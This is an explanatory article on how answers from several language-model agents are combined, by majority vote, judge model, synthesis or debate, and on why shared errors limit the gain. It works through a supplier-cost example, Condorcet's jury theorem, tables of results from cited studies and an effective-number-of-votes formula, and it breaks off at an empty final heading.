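# Combining the answers of several AI agents: voting, judging and synthesis, and how each fails

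## What it takes to turn several agents' answers into one

Developers often put one question to several language models, or to the same model several times, and combine the replies into a single output. An *agent* here is one language model, or one sampled run of it, that contributes an answer. The agents' answers are the *answer pool*, and the procedure that turns the pool into one output is the *aggregation rule*. A rule can count the answers, or have another model pick one of them or write a new one. Developers accept the extra computation because a model's mistakes vary from run to run, and a good rule can remove some of them.

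### A case with five agents

Suppose a company asks five agents which of three suppliers, A, B or C, will cost least over five years. Three agents answer A. One answers B and shows a careful calculation that includes a yearly maintenance fee the others left out. One answers C with little explanation. A question on which the agents disagree is called a *split*.

A *majority vote* returns A, which got three votes, while two other suppliers got one each. Only the final answers count, so the calculation behind B doesn't affect the result. The term also covers wins with less than half the votes, so A would still win with two votes if three other suppliers got one each.

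A *judge* is a model that reads the pool and picks one of its answers. If it checks the maintenance fee and finds the calculation sound, it returns B. Choosing an answer other than the one most agents gave is called an *overruling*. The judge may instead pick A because three agents chose it. It shows *majority bias* if it treats popularity as stronger evidence of truth than it really is.

In *synthesis*, a model reads the pool of answers and writes a new one. The model might conclude that A costs least for contracts under three years and B for longer ones, which no agent proposed. It might also combine a fee from one answer with a discount from another when the two never apply together, and so make a wrong recommendation even though each detail is correct.

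Under a *consensus rule*, the agents would keep discussing until a set share of them, say four of the five, agreed on one supplier.

The best rule here depends on whether the maintenance fee exists, a fact outside the pool of answers. If it does and B is cheapest, B is a *correct minority*, so the vote picks the wrong answer, but a competent judge can still find the right one. If the agent invented the fee and A is cheapest, the vote is right, and a judge that trusts detailed arguments discards a correct majority.

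### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

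Hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, which should make their output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, traces this variation to how servers batch requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. That order depends on batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The laboratory sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0, and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

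Wording the same birthplace in two ways does no harm, but repeated runs also differ in substance. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) reports 16 runs of one reasoning procedure on each of 1,000 test questions. All 16 runs agreed on only 457 questions, and on 90 the two most common answers were within two votes of each other. The winner of the vote also depended partly on chance. Adding 16 more runs on the 201 questions with a lead of six votes or fewer changed the most common answer on 33 of them. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) measures the same kind of instability in frontier models that analyse customer feedback, with the prompt, documents and provider's settings fixed.

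Developers can also make agents differ more on purpose. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes systems that assign each agent a role in its prompt, such as critic or programmer, and systems that draw agents from several model families. Some agents also have tools, such as a web browser. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) covers all these variants by defining an agent as a stochastic function, which takes a question and returns an answer with some randomness.

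Voting and judging require agents that have all answered the same question. OpenAI's developer guide describes a different arrangement, in which a root agent divides a task among subagents and assembles the final answer from their work. Because each subagent handles a different part, they don't produce rival answers to choose between.

### How a debate runs

In a multi-agent debate, each agent first answers alone, which gives the *first-round answers*. The software then copies the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and requests an updated response. It can repeat this step for several rounds before producing a final output.

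*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the process with a word problem. Two agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent made an algebra mistake and answered 225. The second found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answered 595. After reading this solution, the first agent accepted the figure of 140 rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and changed its answer to 560. The second agent kept its answer throughout, and one round later the first also answered 595.

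Designs differ in which answers each agent sees. Every agent may see all the other answers, or only those of a few neighbours, or a central agent may gather the replies and write the update. Du and colleagues found that agents gave way to one another rather easily, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Because agents may never agree, almost every system in Tillmann's review stops after a fixed number of rounds. Some rule must then choose among the remaining answers.

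### Producing the pool and combining it

Papers on debate often report a single accuracy figure for a system that does two separate things: it produces a pool of answers, and it combines them. Choi and colleagues write the two steps apart. Let $y_{i,0}$ be the first-round answer of agent $i$, let $N$ be the number of agents, and let $V$ be a voting function that returns the most frequent answer. A plain vote gives

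$$V(y_{1,0}, \ldots, y_{N,0}).$$

A debate of $T$ rounds first changes each agent's answer from $y_{i,0}$ to $y_{i,T}$ and then applies the same function:

$$V(y_{1,T}, \ldots, y_{N,T}).$$

The two expressions are the same when $T = 0$. The difference in their accuracy measures what the discussion adds. Comparing a five-agent debate with a single agent cannot isolate this effect, because the debate also benefits from having five answers. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, mostly on small open models, the vote alone accounted for most of the gain that earlier work had credited to debate.

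The pool of answers also limits what the combining step can achieve. A vote or a judge can only return an answer that some agent has given. If five agents offer A, B and C and the truth is D, even a perfect judge will be wrong. Suppose that at least one agent is right on 90 questions out of 100, and that the most popular answer is right on 80. A perfect judge would then get ten more questions right than the vote. When all the agents agree, a vote and a judge return the same answer, so adding a judge can help only when they disagree.

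Synthesis does not have this limit. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a selector, which chooses an existing response, from a generative aggregator, whose output can differ from every input. A generative aggregator can therefore be wrong even when every agent was right, which cannot happen with a selector.

A vote or a judge can only pick from the answers the agents have given. Debate also gets past this limit by having the agents revise their answers before the vote. Du and colleagues report cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one.

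### Origins

The case for counting votes is much older than computing, and its classic statement is the jury theorem of 1785, on when a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict. For language models, the usual starting point is Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method, self-consistency, samples many chains of reasoning from one model, sets the reasoning aside and returns the most frequent final answer. For sampled answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ the output is

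$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

the answer $a$ with the highest count. The authors' hypothesis was that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, meet at the same answer more often than faulty ones do. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K rose from 56.5% for a single reply to 74.4%. The method needs final answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For free text, Wang and colleagues noted, someone would first have to define when two answers agree.

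In 2023, Du and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate problems from GSM8K for two rounds. Debate scored 85%, compared with 81% for a majority vote and 77% for a single agent. Its lead over the vote was about as large as the reported uncertainty.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) arranges different models in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer receives the question and all those answers, then writes a new response. A single aggregator model writes the final output. The prompt includes an instruction to synthesize the answers and a warning that some may be biased or incorrect. The standard version used six open models in three layers and beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares replies to everyday instructions. Generating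 and combining answers overlap in this design, because each middle layer combines one pool of answers and produces the next.

### Products and research systems in 2026

Companies now sell multi-agent answering. xAI's *Multi Agent*, a developer page dated November 2026, describes a beta feature in which a version of Grok launches 4 or 16 agents to discuss a query. A leader agent then synthesises their discussion into an answer. The customer pays for every agent's tokens but by default receives only the leader's response and tool calls.

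Council, a mode of Microsoft's Researcher assistant, leaves the final answer to the user. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a March post on Microsoft's blog, describes how an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report on the same question. What the post calls a "judge model" then summarises where the reports agree and where they diverge. It picks neither report, so it is not a judge in the sense of the supplier case. According to Microsoft's support page, the user keeps both reports and can choose one or combine them. The page lists Council under an early-access programme.

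In the research system by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer a research question independently, and Grok 4.6 combines their answers in two stages. It first organises their claims, conflicts and sources into notes, with an instruction not to treat agreement among the answers as proof by itself. A separate run of Grok 4.6 then writes the final answer from the question and the notes, without seeing the original answers. The system saves the notes so that a reviewer can check whether a missing detail was lost in the analysis or in the writing.

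### How the rules can fail

A vote fails when the majority is wrong, and so does a judge with majority bias. In the supplier case, the three agents that answered A all overlooked the same fee. If they are runs of one model, this is unsurprising, because the same training tends to produce the same mistakes. Their three votes may then carry little more information than one, and further runs would make the wrong answer look more reliable without making it more likely to be true.

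One faulty agent can also mislead the rest. It may be a weak model, it may have read a false web page, or an attacker may control it. In a plain vote among five agents, it has one vote, which matters only when the others are closely divided. Discussion gives it more influence, because the other agents read its argument before they vote and may abandon a correct answer. Judges and synthesising models also read the argument, and the calculation in favour of B would look just as careful if the agent had made up the maintenance fee.

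With a judge, the result depends on one model instead of the majority. Tillmann observes that giving one judge this power brings a debate to a clear end but exposes the result to the judge's flaws, such as a preference for answers in a certain position in the list. A judge, like a model that writes the final synthesis, is a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. In Grok's multi-agent mode, if the leader makes a mistake, the customer receives it even when all the other agents found the right answer, and doesn't see the answers that would have exposed it.

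## Counting votes: ballots, thresholds and matching answers

The result of a vote depends on how often the voters are right and on whether the software correctly matches equivalent answers, rather than on a single judge or leader. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem shows how the accuracy of the majority depends on the accuracy of individual voters.

### When a majority is more reliable than one voter

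The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Every voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing the right one. The voters are also independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. For an odd number of voters $N$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

Take five voters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are. There are ten ways to pick which three voters are right, so exactly three are right with probability $10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 = 0.309$. The probability is 0.360 for exactly four and 0.168 for all five. The sum is 0.837, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 31.7%. Adding voters widens the gap:

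| Voters | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |

Above one half, the majority's accuracy climbs towards 100% as the panel grows. Below one half, it falls towards zero.

The probability $p$ applies to one question and can vary widely between questions, which a model's average score on a test doesn't show. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and has a 40% chance on each of the others. Its average is 70%, but a majority vote among five runs scores only about 66%, because voting lowers accuracy on the harder half.

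In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain a drop in their results this way. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A single answer scored 70.0%, and a vote among five samples scored 56.7%. The difference is only four problems, so chance could account for much of it.

Runs of one model are rarely independent, so real panels also gain less than the table suggests.

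### More than two possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, the wrong votes may scatter. Suppose each of five agents is right 40% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers. If the software breaks ties at random, the vote is right 59.6% of the time. If all the mistakes were the same wrong answer, the vote would be right 31.7% of the time.

Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let $K$ be the number of possible answers, $\theta_1$ the probability that an agent gives the right one, and $\theta_2$ the probability of the most common wrong one. The margin is $\Delta = \theta_1 - \theta_2$. If the agents answer independently and $N > K/\Delta^2$, then

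$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\; -\; 1\right)^2}.$$

If the right answer is more likely than each wrong answer, the risk of a wrong result approaches zero as the panel grows, even if the right answer averages less than half the votes. Halving its lead over the nearest rival quadruples the number of agents needed for the guarantee to apply. With four options, that number is more than 400 if the right answer has a 40% chance and its nearest rival 30%, but only 12 if the right answer has a 70% chance and each rival 10%.

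Most panels are much smaller than that. For five agents and four options, the condition requires a margin above 0.89, which only a nearly perfect agent has. Choi and colleagues give another bound that holds for any panel size, provided the agents are right more than half the time. For five agents that are each right 70% of the time, it guarantees only 33% accuracy, while the exact figure is 83.7%. Both bounds describe how accuracy grows with panel size, but for a handful of agents the exact sum is more useful.

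The margin also shows a gap in Yang and colleagues' explanation. They reason that a vote makes the result worse on any problem where the model is right less than half the time. That holds if all the wrong runs give the same answer, but AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the wrong runs can be split among many numbers. A vote does harm there only if some wrong number is more common than the right one, as A is in the supplier case if the maintenance fee is real.

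### Ballots and thresholds

Software can count the agents' final answers directly, as self-consistency does, or it can show every agent the proposed answers and collect a ballot from each. Balloting lets an agent vote for another agent's answer. It also works on free text, because nobody has to define when two answers match.

Ballots differ in how much they record. Suppose the five agents in the supplier case read one another's calculations. Three now rank the suppliers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The rules give different results for the same panel:

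| Rule | What each agent contributes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | One vote | A wins, 3 to 2 |
| Ranked vote | A full ranking; the lowest sum of positions wins | B wins with 8, against 9 for A and 13 for C |
| Approval vote | A vote for every answer it finds acceptable | B wins with 5, if each agent approves its top two |
| Cumulative vote | 25 points to divide among the answers | B wins, 70 to 45, if A's supporters give A 15 and B 10, and B's give B 20 and C 5 |
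| Confidence-weighted vote | One answer and a confidence from 0 to 1 | B wins, 1.8 to 1.5, if B's supporters report 0.9 and A's report 0.5 |
| Majority consensus | Agreement or disagreement; more than half must agree | A, with 60% |
| Supermajority consensus | The same, with a threshold of two thirds | No decision yet |
| Unanimity consensus | The same, with all agents in agreement | No decision yet |

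The ranked, approval and cumulative ballots favour B because every agent places it first or second. Elections use such ballots to find a winner that many people can accept. On a factual question, they help only if an agent's second choice carries some information about the truth.

A confidence-weighted vote returns the answer $a$ with the largest total $\sum_i c_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, where $c_i$ is agent $i$'s confidence in its answer $a_i$. ReConcile, a 2023 system in which different models discuss a question, uses such weights. The weights help if the confident agents are right more often. If a weak agent always reports 0.95, its answers get extra weight.

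### Seven rules on six datasets

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these ballots and the three consensus thresholds, but not confidence weighting. Each group had three agents playing different experts, all running Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Under a consensus rule, the agents spoke in turn and stated whether they agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended once enough of them did. Under a voting rule, they discussed the question for three rounds and then voted.

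Three of the datasets mainly test knowledge: MMLU, with exam questions from 57 subjects, the harder MMLU-Pro, and GPQA, with expert-written science questions. The researchers class the other three as reasoning tests. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, MuSR has murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. The researchers drew between 152 and 375 questions from each dataset and ran every test three times. Scores are the percentage of correct answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, where they measure word overlap with a reference answer.

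| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SQuAD 2.0 | StrategyQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 44.8 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 25.8 |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 53.1 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 29.5 |
| Simple vote | 53.3 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Ranked vote | 49.2 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| Cumulative vote | 52.6 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 55.8 | 61.2 | 56.8 |
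| Approval vote | 43.0 | 29.2 | 31.3 | 46.5 | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Majority consensus | 53.2 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 59.9 | 27.8 |
| Supermajority consensus | 54.6 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 56.4 | 29.3 |
| Unanimity consensus | 54.2 | 36.3 | 30.0 | 43.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 |

From these scores the authors conclude that voting suits reasoning, with an average lead of 13.2 points, and that consensus suits knowledge, with an average lead of 2.8. They left approval voting out of the averages because it so often failed to produce a decision. They also ran the tests with the larger Llama 3 70B. The average for voting minus the average for consensus comes out as follows, in points:

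| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SQuAD 2.0 | StrategyQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −2.3 | −4.9 | −1.3 | +13.1 | +0.2 | +26.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1.1 | −2.6 | −0.6 | +13.5 | +1.0 | −1.3 |

Almost all of the lead on reasoning comes from MuSR and SQuAD 2.0, while the lead on StrategyQA is 0.2 points. The MuSR lead disappears with the larger model. The paper's appendix attributes this to the small model's failure to follow the prompt when it worked alone and under the consensus rules. The 26.4 points therefore mostly reflect a formatting problem that the voting runs avoided.

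On SQuAD 2.0, voting's lead over consensus is just as large with the 70B model. Voting scored 69.9, about the same as a single agent's 69.5, and consensus scored 56.4. With the 8B model, consensus did better on questions that the passage doesn't answer and worse on the rest, as one would expect if the discussions too often ended in "no answer".

The advantage of consensus on knowledge tasks is small compared with the noise. In a group of three, two agents make up 66.7%, which passes both the 50% threshold and the 66% supermajority threshold, so the two rules should behave alike. Yet their scores differ by 3.5 points on StrategyQA. The clearest case for consensus is MMLU-Pro, where all three thresholds beat all four ballots with the small model. Even there, one 70B agent reasoning step by step scored 60.8, higher than any group rule did.

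Different amounts of discussion also complicate the comparison. Discussions lasted 3.38 rounds on average under the voting rules and 1.42 under the consensus rules.

Approval voting failed because the agents tended to approve everything, which produces a tie. On MMLU, 59% of approval votes had reached no decision when the software stopped the discussion after five rounds. Simple votes produced a winner at the first attempt on 99% of questions. Kaesberg and colleagues blame the models' readiness to agree. The form of the ballot may also contribute, because the printed prompt lists one solution per agent, even when two solutions are identical. If all three agents have the same correct answer, an agent can sensibly approve all three entries and still help cause a tie.

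The researchers then varied the size of the group and the length of the discussion, using simple votes on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose slightly as the group grew from one agent to ten. It fell slightly as the discussion grew from one round to ten, apart from a jump at the tenth. An extra round in which agents could challenge the final answer didn't help either, and on StrategyQA and SQuAD 2.0 it made about 3% of the challenged answers worse.

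Accuracy rose when the agents worked more independently. In the standard set-up, one agent writes a draft and the others often just polish it. When every agent had to write its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. When the agents also stopped conversing and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round, accuracy under the voting rules rose by 7.4 points. This fits Condorcet's theorem, under which a vote adds little if the voters have copied one another.

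### Does the best rule depend on the size of the model?

A study of legal questions found a different pattern. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, gave three agents an article of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement, and asked whether the statement follows from the article. Their consensus rule required unanimity at first and accepted a supermajority once time ran out. Their voting rule used ranked ballots after a discussion. The scores below are average accuracies over three years of test questions:

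| Model | One answer | Vote among three separate runs | Consensus | Ranked vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus beat the ranked vote with the two larger models but lost to it with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that capable models find the errors in one another's arguments, so pressure to agree leads to corrections. Weaker models, in their account, accept the first argument they read, so a vote preserves more of their independence.

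The evidence for this explanation is weak. The three test sets have only 82, 73 and 109 questions, so consensus's 3.7-point lead with Qwen3-30B-A3B amounts to about ten questions. That model also did slightly worse alone than Qwen3-8B, despite having more parameters. If ability decided which rule works best, the same rule should have worked best for both models. The Llama 3 results of Kaesberg and colleagues don't fit either, because the average lead of consensus on knowledge questions shrank from 2.8 points to 0.7 when they moved to the larger model.

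For two of the four models, a simple vote among three separate answers, with no discussion, gave the best result. The table probably understates the benefit of voting, because the researchers sampled at temperature 0.1, which produces little variation between answers, and a vote can only help when the answers differ.

### Matching answers that differ in form

Votes are harder to count when a correct answer can take many forms. Suppose ten agents each write a program for the same task. Six of the programs are correct but all differ in wording, and the other four are identical and contain a bug. A vote that compares the text gives the buggy program four votes and each correct program one.

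Correct answers can lose a vote when they are split among different forms. If correct answers have a total probability $p$ and are spread evenly over $M$ forms, each form has a probability of only $p/M$. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time, in six equally common forms, each form appears 10% of the time and loses to a wrong answer caused by a bug that appears 20% of the time.

Yang and colleagues call this "answer fragmentation". They use it to explain why a vote among five samples added only 2.0 points on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and 0.5 points on a test of function calling. These results are weak evidence for that explanation, because the same kind of vote added only 2.8 points on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers.

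Programs allow a direct solution: run them and group those that behave alike. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, tested this with three models from Google's Gemini 3 family. For each task, their method works as follows:

1. A model writes 50 programs, and the software removes any with invalid syntax.
2. The model describes ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list of negative numbers, and produces five examples of each.
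3. The software runs every program on all 50 inputs and records each output, error type or timeout.
4. Programs with identical records form a group.
5. The software picks the largest group whose programs ran without errors, or the largest group overall if every group had errors, and returns its shortest program.

The inputs must make incorrect programs give different outputs from correct ones. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might wrongly start its search from zero, an error that shows only when every number in the list is negative. In one test with Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was 86.6% when the software used only the examples in the task description, 89.4% with random inputs and 97.2% with inputs from the method above. In a separate run, a few inputs gave most of the benefit, with accuracy of 95.1% for five inputs, 96.3% for ten and 97.0% for fifty.

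Jiang and colleagues tried two other ways of counting votes from the same records. One weights each program by how often it runs without an error. The other scores each program by how many others agree with it on each separate input. Once the software could recognise equivalent programs, the three ways of counting showed no statistically significant difference across 18 combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

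The size of the gain depends on the comparison. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks, three of the combinations gave these results:

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | Gemini 3 Flash, medium effort | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valid program, no vote | 97.0% | 96.3% | 90.9% |
| Vote that discards any program with an error | 75.0% | 65.9% | 51.8% |
| Vote by structure of the code | 95.7% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
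| Best vote by behaviour | 98.8% | 96.3% | 92.7% |

The paper emphasises that voting by behaviour beats the vote that discards programs by 19 to 52 points. That vote is a weak baseline because, although it also runs the programs, it discards any that fail on a single generated input. A correct program may fail on an input that the task never allows, and if every program fails once, no votes remain. Voting by behaviour gained at most two points, or about three tasks, over taking the first valid program in these three cases.

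Voting could also do worse than a single answer. On MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, Gemini 3 Flash solved 95.2% of the tasks with one program per task at temperature 0. Behaviour votes among 50 programs per task, sampled at temperature 0.8 with medium effort, solved about 92%. The varied sampling had produced worse programs, and voting didn't make up for it.

Some failures occurred even though a correct program was available. Over all 18 combinations, grouping by behaviour missed such a program 119 times because more of the programs shared a wrong behaviour. Running the code shows which programs behave alike, but the vote still selects a wrong behaviour if it is the most common.

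Numbers need a simpler kind of matching, so that 0.5, 1/2 and 50% count as one answer. For free text, Choi and colleagues suggest grouping answers by similarity of meaning. The software may then merge answers it should keep apart, such as "A costs less than B" and "B costs less than A", which use the same words.

### Ties and unreadable answers

Ties are common in small panels. In the earlier example, where each of five agents gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer ties for first place on 21.6% of questions. With two options, an odd number of agents prevents ties. Adding one more agent to make the number even doesn't improve accuracy. Four agents that are each right 70% of the time, with a coin toss for ties, reach 78.4%, the same as three.

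Kaesberg and colleagues handled a tie with another round of discussion and a new vote. If five rounds produced no winner, the software returned the first agent's solution. Most of the approval votes on MMLU ended this way, so the score of 43.0 largely measures how good the first agent's answers were. Nguyen and colleagues allowed one extra round and one more vote. Both methods let the agents influence one another before they vote again. A developer who wants to keep the votes independent can generate more answers instead, or pass the question to a judge or a person.

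A split vote is also a reason to trust the answer less. Among the models that Nguyen and colleagues call mid-tier, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. Split votes, about a quarter of the total, were right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. If a system returns only the winning answer, the user can't tell whether the vote was split.

Unreadable answers can distort a count even more than ties. An agent may solve the problem and then state the result in a form that the software can't find. Choi and colleagues measured the effect on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They compared the extraction method from the earlier debate experiments by Du and colleagues with their own, which tells every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format:

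| Method | Earlier extraction | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.2% | 87.1% |
| Debate, two rounds | 75.3% | 88.7% |
| Majority vote | 67.0% | 94.0% |

Debate appeared to beat the vote by 8 points with the earlier method, but the vote was ahead by 5 with the fixed format. Much of debate's apparent benefit came from how the software read the answers. A fixed format prevents many misreadings, and if the software still can't read an answer, it can prompt the agent to restate it before dropping the vote.

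## Checking whether the voters share their mistakes

A large majority can be wrong even when the software reads and matches every answer correctly, because agents often fail on the same questions. Condorcet's calculation assumes independent voters, so when agents share mistakes, extra voters improve accuracy less than it predicts.

### How a large majority can be wrong

Suppose a company asks its agents two kinds of questions, and every question has two possible answers. Each agent is right 85% of the time on the first kind, which makes up four fifths of the questions. The other fifth depend on a fact that the agents have usually learned wrongly, and each agent is right on only 10% of those. Each agent's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 70%, the same as in the earlier example of independent voters.

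A majority vote of five agents is right on 97.3% of questions of the first kind and 0.9% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 78.0%, compared with 83.7% if the agents' errors were independent. Adding agents moves accuracy toward 100% on the first kind and toward zero on the second, so overall accuracy can't exceed 80%, the share of questions that are of the first kind.

Unanimity also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If five agents with 70% accuracy were independent, their unanimous answers would be right 98.6% of the time. In this example, unanimous answers are right only 75.0% of the time, because the agents often give the same wrong answer to the second kind of question.

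### The effective number of votes

To measure shared mistakes, mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the shares of questions that models A and B get wrong, and $q_{AB}$ the share that both get wrong. The correlation of their errors is

$$\phi_{AB} = \frac{q_{AB} - q_A q_B}{\sqrt{q_A(1-q_A)\,q_B(1-q_B)}}.$$

The correlation between two agents' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents fail on exactly the same questions. In the example above, each agent is wrong on 30% of questions, so two independent agents would both be wrong on 9%. These two are both wrong on 18%, so the correlation is (0.18 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.43.

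A formula from survey statistics turns the mean correlation over all pairs, $\bar\phi$, into an *effective number of votes* for a panel of $k$ voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}.$$

This is the number of independent voters whose average error would vary as much from question to question as the panel's does. The five agents in the example are worth 1.8 votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models with a mean correlation of 0.391. The result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so at that correlation no panel can exceed about 2.6 effective votes:

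| Voters | Effective votes at a mean correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

### Nine models on three datasets

Kohli's panel came from seven model families (groups of models from the same developer) and included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli calls the models judges because they assess texts, but they count as agents here because each gave its own answer and a majority vote combined the answers.

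In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the model reads two observations and chooses the better of two explanations for what happened in between. Every item has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as the right answer. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares of low, medium and high human disagreement.

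To estimate what independent voting would achieve, Kohli measured how often each model gave each label at each of the three levels of disagreement. Kohli then simulated the nine votes, drawing each one separately from those frequencies.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
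| Predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The vote was 8 to 22 points less accurate than the simulation predicted. It matched the best single model on MNLI but was less accurate than it on the other two datasets, by 6.5 points on SNLI. But a developer needs labelled questions to find out which model is best. Without them, it is fairer to compare the vote with a typical member of the panel. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the vote still gained 4.5 points over picking one at random.

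All nine models gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. When at least one model dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so agreement was some evidence that a label was right. But all nine models were wrong on 51 items, and with independent voters of similar ability we would expect fewer than one such item.

Some of these mistakes are debatable. Of the 51 items that every panel member got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

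Kohli applied the same measure to people, drawing ten human labels at random for each item, and found 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the figure for the models. The comparison favours people because the right answer is defined as the label that people chose most often.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the number of effective votes on MNLI, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the vote's accuracy to 69.2%. On RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two replies, the panel had 1.99 effective votes. Its majority vote scored 92.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 95.5%.

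Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall to some items being harder than others. That estimate uses human disagreement to measure difficulty, but the items that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models. In the invented example, the whole shortfall comes from difficulty, because the agents err independently within each kind of question. The vote loses the same accuracy whether or not difficulty explains the shortfall.

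### Larger and newer panels

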